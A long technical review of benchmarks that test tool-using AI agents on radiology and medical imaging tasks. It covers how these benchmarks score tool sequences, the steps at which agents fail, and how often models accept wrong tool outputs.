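Two radiologists can reach the same sound diagnosis in different ways, so scoring against a single reference sequence may penalise good work. In the nodule case, the agent must segment the nodule before measuring it and compare the scans last, but it could fetch the old scan at any point before the comparison. That allows three valid orders, and requiring an exact match to one would reject the other two. The agent could also measure the nodule on both scans and subtract, without using the comparison tool.

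In Mohammadi's experiment, a rule requiring a fixed sequence of tools caught all 50 cases in which he had swapped one tool for another, and it flagged none of the scripted correct runs. But when he applied it to real agent runs, it flagged 27 of the 47 that his other rules had passed.

One remedy is to write several reference sequences. *AuditKIT* scores each run against the reference it matches best, and uses that reference for every measure. This works well when there are only a few good sequences, but experts have to think of them all in advance.

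Another method is to require only the order that matters. *ToolLIFT* (2026) scores the links between calls, where one call uses another's output. The nodule reference has three such links: from segmentation to measurement, from measurement to comparison, and from the old scan to comparison. The agent completed only the first, so its recall of links is 33%, although it made three of the four calls. This score reveals more about the missing comparison than a count of tool names does, and it doesn't depend on when the agent fetched the old scan.

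End-state checks avoid penalizing valid sequences of tool calls that differ from a reference, but they also accept bad sequences. Evaluators can combine them with a looser check of the steps, as *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) does for chemistry agents. There, a correct solution with fewer calls than the reference still counts as valid, and the tool score is only extra information.

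### ABRA: agents in a working image viewer

*How Well Can Modern LLMs Act as Agent Cores in Radiology Environments?* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early radiology benchmark, RadA-BenchPlat. It gave agents simulated tools that never failed and written patient records instead of images, so that planning could be tested separately from image reading. A 2026 revision added 165 real cases and working tools.

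*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, May 2026) tested planning and image reading together. It connects a model to a working radiology viewer and a server of real chest CT and breast MRI scans. Its 21 tools let the agent scroll through slices, adjust the contrast, switch between image series, draw outlines and submit reports. In most tasks, the agent starts with only the instruction and the viewer's current settings, so it must request any image it needs.

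The benchmark has 655 tasks, and programs do all the scoring:

Total = 0.20 × planning + 0.30 × execution + 0.50 × outcome

The planning score is the F1 score for tool names, regardless of order or arguments. The program deducts 0.05 for each call beyond the number in the reference sequence, up to a total of 0.30, and the score can't go below zero. The agent in the nodule case would get 0.86.

The execution score combines the share of calls that ran without an error (40%), the quality of their arguments (20%), efficiency (25%) and recovery from errors (15%). A call that draws a circle on healthy lung still counts as successful if it runs without an error.

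How the outcome is scored depends on the task. For a lesion outline, the program divides the area where the agent's and experts' outlines overlap by the total area they cover. It then adjusts for the shape the agent chose, so that a well-placed circle doesn't lose marks for being round. For a single new lesion, the agent gets full marks for a location within 20 pixels of the right spot, and none for one more than 40 pixels away or on the wrong slice. An agent that never submits an answer gets zero.

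### ABRA's results by task

Maksudov and colleagues ran ten models once on each task. The five proprietary models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 preview). The five open-weight models were Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 14B, Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2.5. Newer models now exist. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

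| Task | Number | Planning | Execution | Outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate the viewer | 60 | 0.02–0.99 | 0.77–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | Seven models |
| Look up scan details | 90 | 0.51–0.96 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.56–1.00 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5 |
| Identify scan type or display setting | 99 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.43–0.88 | Gemma 4 |
| Outline a lung nodule | 151 | 0.57–0.80 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.00–0.25 | Gemini 3 Flash |
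| Outline nodules, with perfect detector | 51 | 0.51–0.90 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.69–1.00 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Report on a breast MRI | 50 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.71–1.00 | 0.06–0.64 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Report on a breast MRI, with perfect detector | 50 | 0.61–0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58–1.00 | Eight models |
| Find new lesions on a follow-up CT | 104 | 0.05–0.61 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.00–0.02 | Ministral 3 14B |

The models could operate the viewer but rarely found lesions. On tasks that required marking a nodule on a single slice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically placed its outline 116 pixels from the nodule's centre, even though most prompts named the slice. A typical nodule covered 120 square pixels, the area of a circle with a radius of about 6 pixels. Gemini 3 Flash was closer, at 34 pixels, but still usually missed.

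The breast reports are harder to interpret because a model can score points by guessing. Some categories are much more common than others, and a nearly correct answer earns partial credit. Guessing in this way doesn't help a model find a new lesion, and no model scored above 0.02 on that task.

The total scores hide these failures. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.00 for outcome when outlining nodules, but its total for the task was 0.45 because its tool calls ran smoothly. Across all 655 tasks, the ten models' totals ranged only from 0.64 to 0.70.

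### When the planning score misleads

When operating the viewer, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.98 for outcome but only 0.02 for planning. It took an average of 7.8 turns on tasks that usually needed one or two calls. If the reference has one call and the agent makes that call plus six others, its F1 is 2 / (7 + 1), or 0.25. The deduction for six extra calls is 0.30, so its planning score is zero. The low score correctly reflects the agent's inefficiency, but it doesn't mean the agent failed to work out what to do.

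The score is less fair when a task requires a search. The reference for finding a single new lesion has 28 calls, far too few to examine every slice of two CT scans, so an agent that searched thoroughly would lose marks. The references come from templates that no radiologist has reviewed, and Maksudov and colleagues acknowledge that the references may omit valid ways of doing the harder tasks. They plan to record radiologists doing the same tasks and use those recordings as references.

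### What a perfect detector changes

In two task types, a simulated detector gives the agent the correct finding. For a lung nodule, it returns the experts' outline, and the agent only has to copy this into the viewer. The best outcome score rises from 0.25 to 1.00, and the lowest is 0.69. The two sets of nodule tasks are not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Maksudov and colleagues conclude that perception, not tool use, is the main obstacle. The results support this for these tasks, but the detector handles the diagnosis and the drawing for the agent as well as the visual search, and it is never wrong. The test therefore shows that most models can relay a correct finding, but not how they would handle a real detector's mistakes.

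Some models struggled even with this. Gemma 4 changed the detector's outline in 10 of 23 single-slice tasks. Gemini 3 Pro consulted the detector in all 50 breast MRI tasks but submitted no report in 21 of them. Kimi K2.5 changed the lesion's stated location within the breast in 31 of 50 reports but still had an outcome score of 0.94, because location counts for only 10% of it. A doctor planning a biopsy would probably give that error more weight.

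The evidence from the 655 tasks is also limited. All 151 nodule-outlining tasks without the detector come from 22 nodules in nine patients, so their results are not independent. Each model was also run only once per task.

ABRA also makes choosing a tool fairly easy, because the agent sees only the tools for its type of task and many prompts spell out the steps. Zheng and colleagues found that choosing and connecting tools can be a serious problem when there are many more tools. When they increased the number of simulated tools from at most 15 to 169, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the whole chain without a failure fell from 85.6% to 42.5%. Since those tools always worked, poor image reading can't explain the drop.

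## At which step do agents fail?

Agents fail at different steps in two 2026 benchmarks. In MedCTA (Ashraf and colleagues), most runs go wrong at or before the first tool call. In DeepTumorVQA (Chen, Xiao and colleagues), nearly all tool calls are valid, and about half of the failures come after the agent has received correct values. The benchmarks use different tasks, but differences between their harnesses probably explain much of the contrast.

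### The tasks in MedCTA

MedCTA (June 2026) has 107 tasks that use radiology images, pathology slides and scanned reports. The agent has five tools, which read the text in an image, describe the whole image, describe a chosen region, search a saved set of web results, and do arithmetic. None of them outlines organs or classifies diseases, so they are much less specialised than MedRAX's tools.

Ashraf and colleagues started from existing medical questions and rewrote them to hide which tools were needed. One original question was about the type of thrombosis (blood clot) in an image. A language model expanded it into instructions to locate two named veins and check each for a clot. Because that draft revealed the steps, human annotators shortened it to "Based on the CT image, what type of venous thrombosis is present?" Clinicians then checked that the question made medical sense and that the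 image and tools were enough to answer it.

The final question doesn't mention the tools, but it is almost the same as the original, which could be answered just by looking at the image. A good VLM might therefore answer it without any tools. MedCTA's reference trajectories still include tool calls because the prompt used to draft them required at least two. Annotators removed unnecessary steps from the drafts, and clinicians reviewed the results. The finished trajectories have two to four calls, averaging 3.1.

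### Eight scores for each model

The first four scores come from testing one step at a time. The next three come from an LLM judge that reads the trajectory of a full run, and the last is for the final answer. All eight scores range from 0 to 100.

| Score | What it measures | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Whether the harness can read the model's output | 35.27 | 24.78 | 33.93 |
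| Tool choice | Whether the next tool matches the reference | 23.46 | 8.80 | 10.56 |
| Arguments | Whether the inputs are valid and make clinical sense | 12.61 | 0.59 | 7.04 |
| Summary | Whether the model draws the expected conclusion from the evidence so far | 35.51 | 39.25 | 32.71 |
| Clinical faithfulness | Whether the reasoning follows a sensible clinical order | 17.52 | 14.11 | 8.50 |
| Context integration | Whether the reasoning uses the tool outputs | 14.21 | 14.86 | 10.09 |
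| Completeness | Whether the reasoning covers all the necessary findings | 18.60 | 23.83 | 11.50 |
| Final answer | Whether the answer matches an accepted one | 31.54 | 31.32 | 27.80 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest final-answer score of the 18 models, and Qwen3-8B had the highest of the open-weight models. GPT-oss-20B had the lowest, at 3.18. Newer models now exist. With only 107 tasks, a gap of a few points could easily be due to chance.

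Picking one of the five tools at random would be right about 20% of the time, and only GPT-5.4 scored higher than that on tool choice. A model that named a tool at every step should score about 20% even if it chose blindly, so most of the models must often have answered too early or written something the harness couldn't read, both of which score zero.

### Interface errors and missing calls

Ashraf and colleagues also recorded what went wrong when the models ran on their own:

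| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs with an interface error | 64.2% |
| Runs with fewer tool calls than the reference | 99.2% |
| Failures that began with a format or interface error | 58.3% |
| Failures that began with the wrong choice of tool | 41.6% |

No model produced a single strictly correct trajectory. Five runs called the same tools as the reference in the same order, but all five ended with a wrong answer. The published counts imply 2,033 runs, or 107 for each of 19 models. The 19th is presumably GPT-4o, which Ashraf and colleagues kept off the main leaderboard because they had used it to help draft the tasks.

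The 99.2% figure counts any run that was shorter than the reference, even if the answer was right, so it does not show near-universal failure. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer tool calls than the reference on every task, yet they had the two highest final-answer scores. Claude Opus 4.6 never started with the reference's first tool. Qwen3.5-9B did so on 33.6% of tasks, the highest rate of any model, but scored only 21.64 for its answers.

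Sorting failed runs by their first error also biases the count toward early steps. An agent has to choose a tool and write a readable call before it can misread a result, so a run with both an early and a late mistake counts only as an early failure, even if the late mistake is what made the answer wrong.

### The sentinel-node task

One task is to identify, from a bar chart, which methods doctors used to look for cancer in sentinel nodes, the lymph nodes that a cancer is likely to reach first. The chart compares a standard tissue stain, H&E, with four molecular markers. The steps in the reference trajectory are to describe the chart, read its labels, search for the tests the labels refer to, and check part of the chart again. The accepted answer is conventional histology (examining tissue under a microscope), H&E staining, and two laboratory methods for detecting genetic material, RT-PCR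 and Southern blot.

GPT-5.4 called no tools and answered with immunohistochemistry (another kind of tissue staining) and RT-PCR. Qwen3.5-9B eventually read the labels correctly after repeated interface errors, but didn't use them in its answer. It listed methods such as dye injection and radioactive tracing, which help surgeons find the sentinel nodes but don't show whether those nodes contain cancer.

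GPT-5.4 failed because it didn't gather the evidence, while Qwen3.5-9B had the evidence but didn't use it. If failures are classified by the first error, however, Qwen3.5-9B's run would count as an interface failure.

The reference also has problems. Its answer includes Southern blot, but none of its tool outputs mentions the test, so an agent could follow every step and still have no basis for that part of the answer. The drafting prompt required keeping the original answer word for word, which may explain the mismatch. In another task, the reference describes an MRI as coronal (a front view), but its steps report a round airway in the middle of the neck, which a horizontal slice usually shows.

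### Did the agents see the images?

Ashraf and colleagues don't state whether the harness passed the image itself to the model. They write in their appendix that each agent receives the clinical context, which they define as including images. But the agent prompt they print is entirely text, and nine of the 18 models, including Qwen3-8B, can't accept images, so those nine could work only from the question and the tools' written outputs.

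Running text-only models in this way is not unusual. The tools analyze the images, and the language model is used to choose which requests to send them. MedCTA's prompt is adapted from GTA, an earlier test of general-purpose agents. *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* (2024) compares agents on GTA and another benchmark, including agents controlled by text-only models such as LLaMA-3-70B.

The results suggest that the vision-language models (VLMs) may also not have received the images. Qwen3-8B, which can't process images, scored higher than two VLMs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (25.33) and Gemini 3 Flash (25.87). When Ashraf and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the images and no tools, it scored 60.74, almost twice its score as an agent. If the agent had also received the images, it should have scored about the same when it skipped the tools.

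GPT-5.4's mistakes fit this explanation too. In the thrombosis task, the image was an abdominal CT scan showing clots in the veins leading to the liver. GPT-5.4 described a chest CT and answered pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. That answer is a plausible guess from the question's wording alone, but it would be a strange mistake for a model that could see the scan. None of this is proof, since a model can misread an image and a long tool prompt can make it less accurate. Rerunning the task with the images clearly attached would settle the question.

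### How much did the harness contribute to the errors?

The harness required models to write each tool call as text in a fixed format, with separate fields for the thought, the tool's name and its arguments. In the thrombosis task, GPT-5.4's first call failed because the model included its interpretation of the scan in the arguments. This was the model's mistake, but a stricter interface that accepted only the required fields might have prevented it.

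Other tests suggest that the pairing of model and harness matters a lot. On MedCTA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.35 for format and 0.00 for arguments. On DeepTumorVQA, it supplied the expected arguments 95% of the time and gave a readable answer to 97.8% of questions. In ABRA, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash could all operate a radiology viewer. These tests use different tools, but the calls in MedCTA aren't especially hard to write, and two of its five tools need only an image.

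Interface errors affected 49% of runs by proprietary models and 78% of runs by open-weight ones. The harness probably caused many of the proprietary models' errors, since those models succeed elsewhere. The share is unknown because Ashraf and colleagues didn't run the same models on the same tasks with another call format.

Fixing the interface alone might not raise the scores much. Among proprietary models, 14.3% of runs without an interface error ended in a correct answer, compared with 14.1% of all runs. For open-weight models, the figures were 7.5% and 7.6%. However, the runs without errors may include many blind guesses, because a run can avoid interface errors by never calling a tool. All four rates are well below the final-answer scores, so this analysis apparently used a stricter definition of a correct answer.

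### Supplying the correct next tool

Ashraf and colleagues then told three models which tool to call at each step. The models still had to write the arguments and the final answer. The table also includes the models that they tested both as agents and without tools:

| Model | No tools | Agent choosing its own tools | Agent given the correct next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.74 | 31.54 | 49.50 |
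| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not reported | 31.32 | 66.40 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Not reported | 21.64 | 49.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.65 | 23.08 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.84 | 25.87 | Not tested |

Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is controlling the tools (choosing them, keeping to the format and knowing when to stop), and that medical knowledge and perception matter less. The results support part of this conclusion, since all three models gave much better answers when they no longer had to decide which tool to call.

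But the test changes several things at once. Naming each tool also fixes the number of calls, so the agent can't stop too early. If the agents couldn't see the images, it also guarantees them a written description they would otherwise have lacked. The gain may therefore come partly from that description, and would be smaller for an agent that could already see the image.

GPT-5.4's scores suggest that control is not the whole problem. It scored 11 points lower with the correct tools than with no tools. Either the tools made its answers worse even though it could still see the image, or it had only the tools' descriptions, which were less useful than seeing the image itself.

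The test also leaves many errors unexplained. GPT-5.4 fell 68.5 points short of a perfect score when it chose its own tools, and supplying the correct tools recovered 18 of those points (26%). The share was 36% for Qwen3.5-9B and 51% for Claude Opus 4.6. The remaining errors could come from bad tool arguments, poor tool outputs, flawed references, or gaps in perception and medical knowledge. Ashraf and colleagues ran no test that supplied the missing knowledge, so we can't tell from their results whether missing knowledge or poor control causes more errors.

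MedCTA therefore shows that these models used its tools badly in this harness, but not that control is the main weakness of medical agents in general.

### DeepTumorVQA divides the diagnosis into stages

Chen and colleagues designed DeepTumorVQA (May 2026) to show where a diagnosis goes wrong. It contains 476,000 questions about 9,262 CT scans of the abdomen, and the main test uses 10,000 of them. The questions fall into four stages:

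| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Is there a lesion in the liver? |
| Measurement | What is the volume of the right kidney? |
| Visual reasoning | Which kidney is larger? |
| Medical reasoning | Does this patient have fatty liver? |

Later stages use the results of earlier ones. To check for fatty liver, the agent looks up the criterion, measures the density of the liver and the spleen, and divides the liver's density by the spleen's. A ratio below 1.0 suggests fatty liver. For example, densities of 42.1 for the liver and 119.8 for the spleen on the CT density scale give a ratio of 0.35.

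The agent can outline an organ or lesion, measure it, and look up medical criteria, using at most eight steps. In the main tool test, the measurements come from outlines approved by radiologists. Chen and colleagues used the same measurements to calculate the correct answers, so inaccurate tools can't explain an agent's mistakes.

These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B, in percent:

| Setup | Recognition | Measurement | Visual reasoning | Medical reasoning | Overall |
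|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 58.4 | 29.3 | 38.4 | 27.4 | 38.5 |
| Image and exact tools | 50.1 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 52.3 | 48.5 |
| Same, without the measuring tool | 57.1 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| Measurements given as text, no image or tools | 68.8 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 59.1 | 54.4 |

The runs covered different numbers of questions. The run without the measuring tool covered only 1,145, so its scores are less precise.

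### Do the errors begin with measurement?

Chen and colleagues conclude that measurement is the main bottleneck, because accuracy without tools drops sharply between recognition and measurement. Much of this drop comes from the question format. Recognition questions have two options and measurement questions have four, so the accuracy expected from guessing falls from 50% to 25%. Qwen3.5-9B was already struggling to recognise lesions, scoring only 8 points above chance, and it scored 4 points above chance on measurement.

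The experiments with tools are better evidence that measurement matters. Exact tools more than doubled Qwen3.5-9B's measurement score and nearly doubled its medical reasoning score. Both gains disappeared when Chen and colleagues removed the measuring tool. Stronger models can benefit even more. Gemini 3 Flash's overall score rose from 38.8% to 61.9% with exact tools.

The benchmark's design partly explains this, because a program calculates many of the answers from the measurements. Diagnoses that depend on the texture or edges of a tumour might benefit less. Measuring by eye is also hard for people. Two radiologists who looked through the full scans got only 38% and 40% of a small set of measurement questions right.

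A closer view of the image did not make up for the lack of a measurement. The overall accuracy of Meissa-4B, a small medical model from the same research group, fell from 38.2% to 31.5% when it could only crop the image and look up criteria. In one case, it estimated a kidney's dimensions from the cropped image and calculated a volume of 105 cm³, when the correct volume was 203 cm³.

### Failures with exact measurements

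A perfect agent would answer every measurement question correctly with these tools, since they return the numbers behind the answer key. Qwen3.5-9B got 64.8%. Across all four stages, it failed on about 51.5% of questions, for these reasons:

| Reason for failure | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Drew the wrong conclusion from correct values | About 25% |
| Reached the step limit | 17–18% |
| Made too few tool calls | About 9% |
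| Made an invalid tool call | Less than 0.5% |

In 44% of the wrong conclusions, the agent applied a medical threshold incorrectly. Some agents, for example, took a liver-to-spleen ratio above 1.0 as a sign of fatty liver. The rest came from making an arithmetic mistake (28%), using only part of the evidence (18%) and choosing the wrong option after getting the right value (10%).

These groups overlap. Chen and colleagues give an agent that measured the liver but not the spleen as an example of a wrong conclusion, but it could equally count as an example of too few calls. Four of the 42 question types require details the tools don't return, such as which organ lies next to a lesion, so failures on those questions may have nothing to do with how the agent used its tools.

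Agents that reached the step limit were often repeating work. In one case, Meissa-4B had to decide whether a patient had signs of portal hypertension, or high pressure in the veins leading to the liver. By its fourth step, it had the two values it needed, liver density and spleen volume. It then outlined both organs again, took two unnecessary measurements and ran out of steps without giving an answer.

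Qwen3.5-9B's recognition score fell to 50.1%, the level of guessing, even though the outlining tool reports whether a lesion exists. In a breakdown of part of these runs, the model passed the expected arguments only 36% of the time on recognition questions. For instance, it may have asked for an outline of the liver instead of the liver tumour, which would not show whether there was a tumour.

Giving the model the measurements as text removes all these problems with calling tools. With the measurements supplied this way, Qwen3.5-9B's overall score rose from 48.5% to 54.4%, even though it no longer had the image. Operating the tools had therefore lowered its score by about 6 points, but it still got 45.6% of the questions wrong when given the measurements. For this model and these tasks, errors in using the evidence were a bigger problem than errors in calling the tools.

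The result depends on the model. Meissa-4B scored 33.0% with measurements alone, lower than its 46.0% as an agent with exact tools. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its weaker arithmetic and reasoning.

### What training fixed

Chen and colleagues almost eliminated the loops by training Meissa-4B on 20,000 worked examples of tool use. The share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 23.2% to 0.3%. Overall accuracy with exact tools rose from 46.0% to 63.8%, but the trained model still got more than a third of the questions wrong.

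Training the same model on 428,000 ordinary questions and answers raised its accuracy without tools to 66.3%, slightly above that of the agent trained to use tools. The agent was more accurate on measurement (78.3% compared with 66.7%) but less accurate on recognition, visual reasoning and medical reasoning. The comparison is uneven because the model without tools had far more training examples.

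Qwen3.5-9B rarely looked up medical criteria, but this was often harmless, apparently because it already knew many of the common ones. It used the lookup tool in only 1.3% of its calls, although the reference trajectories required it for 19% of questions. When Chen and colleagues removed the tool, overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.6%, a change about the size of the margin of error. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 52.3% to 47.1%, so the tool may help with some diagnoses.

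### A classification of failures by step

Failures in both benchmarks fit into six steps. Each step can be tested by correcting it alone and checking whether the answer improves.

| Step | Typical failure | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The agent writes a call that the harness can't read | Use a different call format |
| Tool choice | The agent measures an organ again when it needs the diagnostic criteria | Name the correct next tool |
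| Arguments | The agent requests the liver's volume when it needs its density | Supply the correct arguments |
| Reading the output | The agent reads the labels on a chart, then ignores them | State the key result in plain text |
| Stopping | The agent measures one kidney and guesses which is larger | Require the missing step |
| Conclusion | The agent has the right values but applies the threshold backwards | Supply the rule or do the calculation |

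Stopping too late and stopping too early are the same kind of failure, because in both cases the agent misjudges whether it has enough evidence. But they need opposite remedies, since a rule that forces more tool calls would help an agent that guesses and further slow one that already repeats itself.

The rate of argument errors also depends on the tool. When agents in MedCTA chose the correct tool, the arguments were faulty in about 1% of 118 calls to describe a whole image, but in four of 10 calls to describe a region. A region call needs coordinates, so the agent must already know roughly where to look. An argument error in these calls may therefore be a failure to find the lesion.

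A run can fail at several steps, and some failures don't affect the answer. Meissa-4B once graded a patient's fatty liver as severe after measuring only the liver, without looking up the grading criteria. The grade was right because the liver's density was 28.4, and anything below 39 counts as severe. At a density of 52, close to the boundary between mild and moderate, the same shortcut could easily have given the wrong grade.

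## What happens when a tool is wrong?

A medical imaging tool can fail without giving any sign of it. Glaucoma, for example, damages the optic nerve. In a fundus photograph, which shows the back of the eye, the end of the nerve appears as a pale disc with a hollow in the middle, called the cup. Glaucoma enlarges the cup, so doctors screen for it by comparing the cup's height with the disc's. If the disc is 200 pixels high and the cup is 100, the cup-to-disc ratio is 0.50. If a segmentation tool wrongly outlines the cup as 140 pixels high, it returns 0.70, which looks just as precise as a correct ratio.

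In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) call this silent failure. If the wrong output then turns an answer that would have been correct into a wrong one, they call that evidence hijacking.

An agent that also sees the image could notice a tool's mistake, but it may trust the tool instead. In one test of the Meissa agent, a segmenter asked to outline "gastrointestinal tissue" returned an area of 121,312 pixels, and the model wrongly concluded that the tissue was there, although the size of an outline is not evidence that it is correct. Chen and colleagues list this among the agent's typical failures.

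### Measuring over-trust

Researchers usually measure over-trust by comparing a model's answers before and after it receives a wrong tool output. If a model gets 200 cases right by itself and 50 of those wrong afterwards, the wrong outputs have overturned 25% of its correct answers. Cases it got wrong at the start don't count, because there was no correct answer to overturn.

The rate at which correct answers change after a wrong tool output is hard to interpret alone. Some answers would have changed anyway, so researchers also need to measure how often correct answers change after a correct output. A model that ignores every tool would get a perfect score, so they also need to check that correct outputs still help.

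### Corrupted search results and calculations

Two studies outside medicine have measured over-trust on a larger scale. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and secretly edited the tools' output. Their adoption rate is how often the agent's final answer contains the false content it received. Their override rate is the same figure for only the questions that the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

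| Tool | Typical edit | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A former German chancellor replaces the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| AI assistant that summarises documents | A false claim replaces a main claim | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | The result is up to twice or down to half its true size, sometimes with the wrong sign | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The 68.0% for web search looks worse than it is, because people use search to find facts that a model doesn't have, and the editing removed the right answer from the results. The agent therefore had no accurate source to check them against. The arithmetic results are harder to excuse, because the correct answer never changes and the models could often work it out. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems without the tool, but it adopted the tool's false result on 60.2% of the ones it could solve.

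Many of the 14 models are small, but larger ones also had this weakness. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had override rates of 33% to 40%.

Some models passed on false tool results even when their written reasoning mentioned a problem. In reasoning mode, when Qwen3-235B adopted a false calculation, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of final answers that repeated false search results or calculations included a warning to the user. A doctor who reads only the final answer would therefore rarely learn of such a conflict.

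Instructions made the models a little less likely to adopt false tool results. When Yang and colleagues told six of the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, adoption of false calculations fell from 40.2% to 30.4%, and accuracy did not fall when the tool was right. Telling the models to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered adoption of false search results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the results were correct.

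### ToolGate: mistakes by real tools

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that real tools made on general images. They had an agent running on Qwen3-VL-30B choose an answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 tool calls. The answer went from wrong to right in 11.8% of calls and from right to wrong in 9.9%.

A tool call can turn an agent's right answer into a wrong one even when the tool's output is correct, so Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to check a sample of 1,000 tool outputs against the images. The model classified 802 as verifiable. In 309 of those cases, the tool's output was wrong and the agent's earlier answer was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of the 309 (13.9%).

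The 13.9% figure is only a rough estimate. When Liu and colleagues ran the check twice, the two runs disagreed on whether the output was verifiable or correct for 35% of the outputs. If the VLM labelled many correct outputs as wrong, the true rate is probably higher, since correct outputs should overturn fewer correct answers.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using objects known to be in the picture. It replaced the detector's output with a message. When the message correctly reported the object, the model gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible. When the message falsely reported that the detector had found nothing, the average fell to 0.142. Telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised it only to 0.461.

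ToolGate is a small classifier that decides whether to allow each tool call. It reduced the average number of calls per question from 2.73 to about 1, while accuracy rose slightly, from 70.8% to 71.2%. Accuracy reached 72.5% when the classifier's training included runs on the same benchmarks. But ToolGate decides before the tool runs, so it can't detect a wrong output.

### False findings on radiology images

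*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a small before-and-after test of newer models on radiology images. Four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions and then received a finding that contradicted the correct answer, either from a tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

| Model | Correct at first | Abandoned after tool output | Abandoned after radiologist's statement |
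|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 16 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (43%) | 12 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20%) | 13 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (8%) | 10 (77%) |

The low rates for tool outputs don't show that the newer models distinguished correct tool outputs from wrong ones. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, so the tool's output mostly had no effect on its answers. Sonnet 5 didn't call the tool in 7 of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in those cases. It called the tool in the other 8 and changed a correct answer in 3 of them.

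The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few questions, but for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 the difference between the two columns is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Either the source or the format of the information could have caused the difference, since the radiologist's statement arrived as ordinary text in the conversation, while the tool's finding arrived as structured data after a request.

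Yang and colleagues found the opposite with arithmetic. Six models adopted 40.2% of false results from the code executor but only 1.8% of the same results when the user supplied them. A model that resists false information from one source may therefore accept it from another, which matters for agents that read both tool outputs and doctors' notes.

It was hard to tell from the written explanations that a model had been misled. In one case, Opus 5 first said that the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs, had its normal curve. After the false statement, it said this curve was lost and agreed with the radiologist. Someone who read only the second explanation would see a confident description of the image.

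Doctors can over-trust tools too. In a mammography experiment that Roy and colleagues cite, wrong AI suggestions reduced very experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5%.

### How often tools hijacked the diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues tested evidence hijacking with real medical tools on two imaging tasks and one text task:

| Task | Cases | Tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
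| Glaucoma in fundus photographs | 400 | Outlines of the cup and disc from three segmenters, with the ratios |
| Pneumonia in children's chest X-rays | 431 | Findings or reports from three models, plus a search for similar cases |
| Written medical questions | 6,111 | Six passages from a search of medical texts |

The model that answered the questions was Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight VLM. It answered each question eight times, and the most common answer counted.

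On the glaucoma task, showing the model all three outlines turned 178 correct answers into wrong ones. That is 44.5% of all 400 cases, and a higher share of the cases the model got right without the tools. The figure is hard to compare directly with ToolGate's 13.9%, which covers only cases where the first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong.

Some of the 178 answers may have changed even though all three outlines were right, but wrong outlines clearly caused many of the errors. Zhang and colleagues counted an outline as wrong if its ratio was off by more than 0.10. When the model saw all three outlines, its accuracy was 83% if none was wrong, 61% if one was wrong and below 50% if two or three were. The amount of input can't explain this drop, because every case had three outlines.

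Balanced accuracy hides almost all of this harm, falling only from 63.6% without the outlines to 62.7% with them. An invented split of the 400 patients shows how this could happen:

| | No outlines | All three outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma patients found | 24 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 311 of 320 | 133 of 320 |
| Accuracy | 83.8% | 50.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63.6% | 62.7% |

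Here the outlines make 178 correct answers wrong and 43 wrong answers correct. There are four times as many healthy patients as glaucoma patients, so each glaucoma patient counts four times as much in the balanced score, and the 43 corrections almost offset the 178 new errors. But a clinic using the outlines would refer 187 healthy people for further tests instead of 9.

### Usable information

A tool's output can make a model's diagnosis worse even though the model already has the image the tool used. In standard information theory, processing data can't add information about the answer, so an outline computed from a photograph contains no information about the diagnosis that the photograph lacks. An observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the outline and could ignore its mistakes.

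*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts from the limited computing power of real observers. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but most readers can't use it until it is decrypted, even though decryption adds no information in the standard sense. Similarly, a correct outline of the cup can make the information in an image usable to a model that has trouble seeing the cup's edge.

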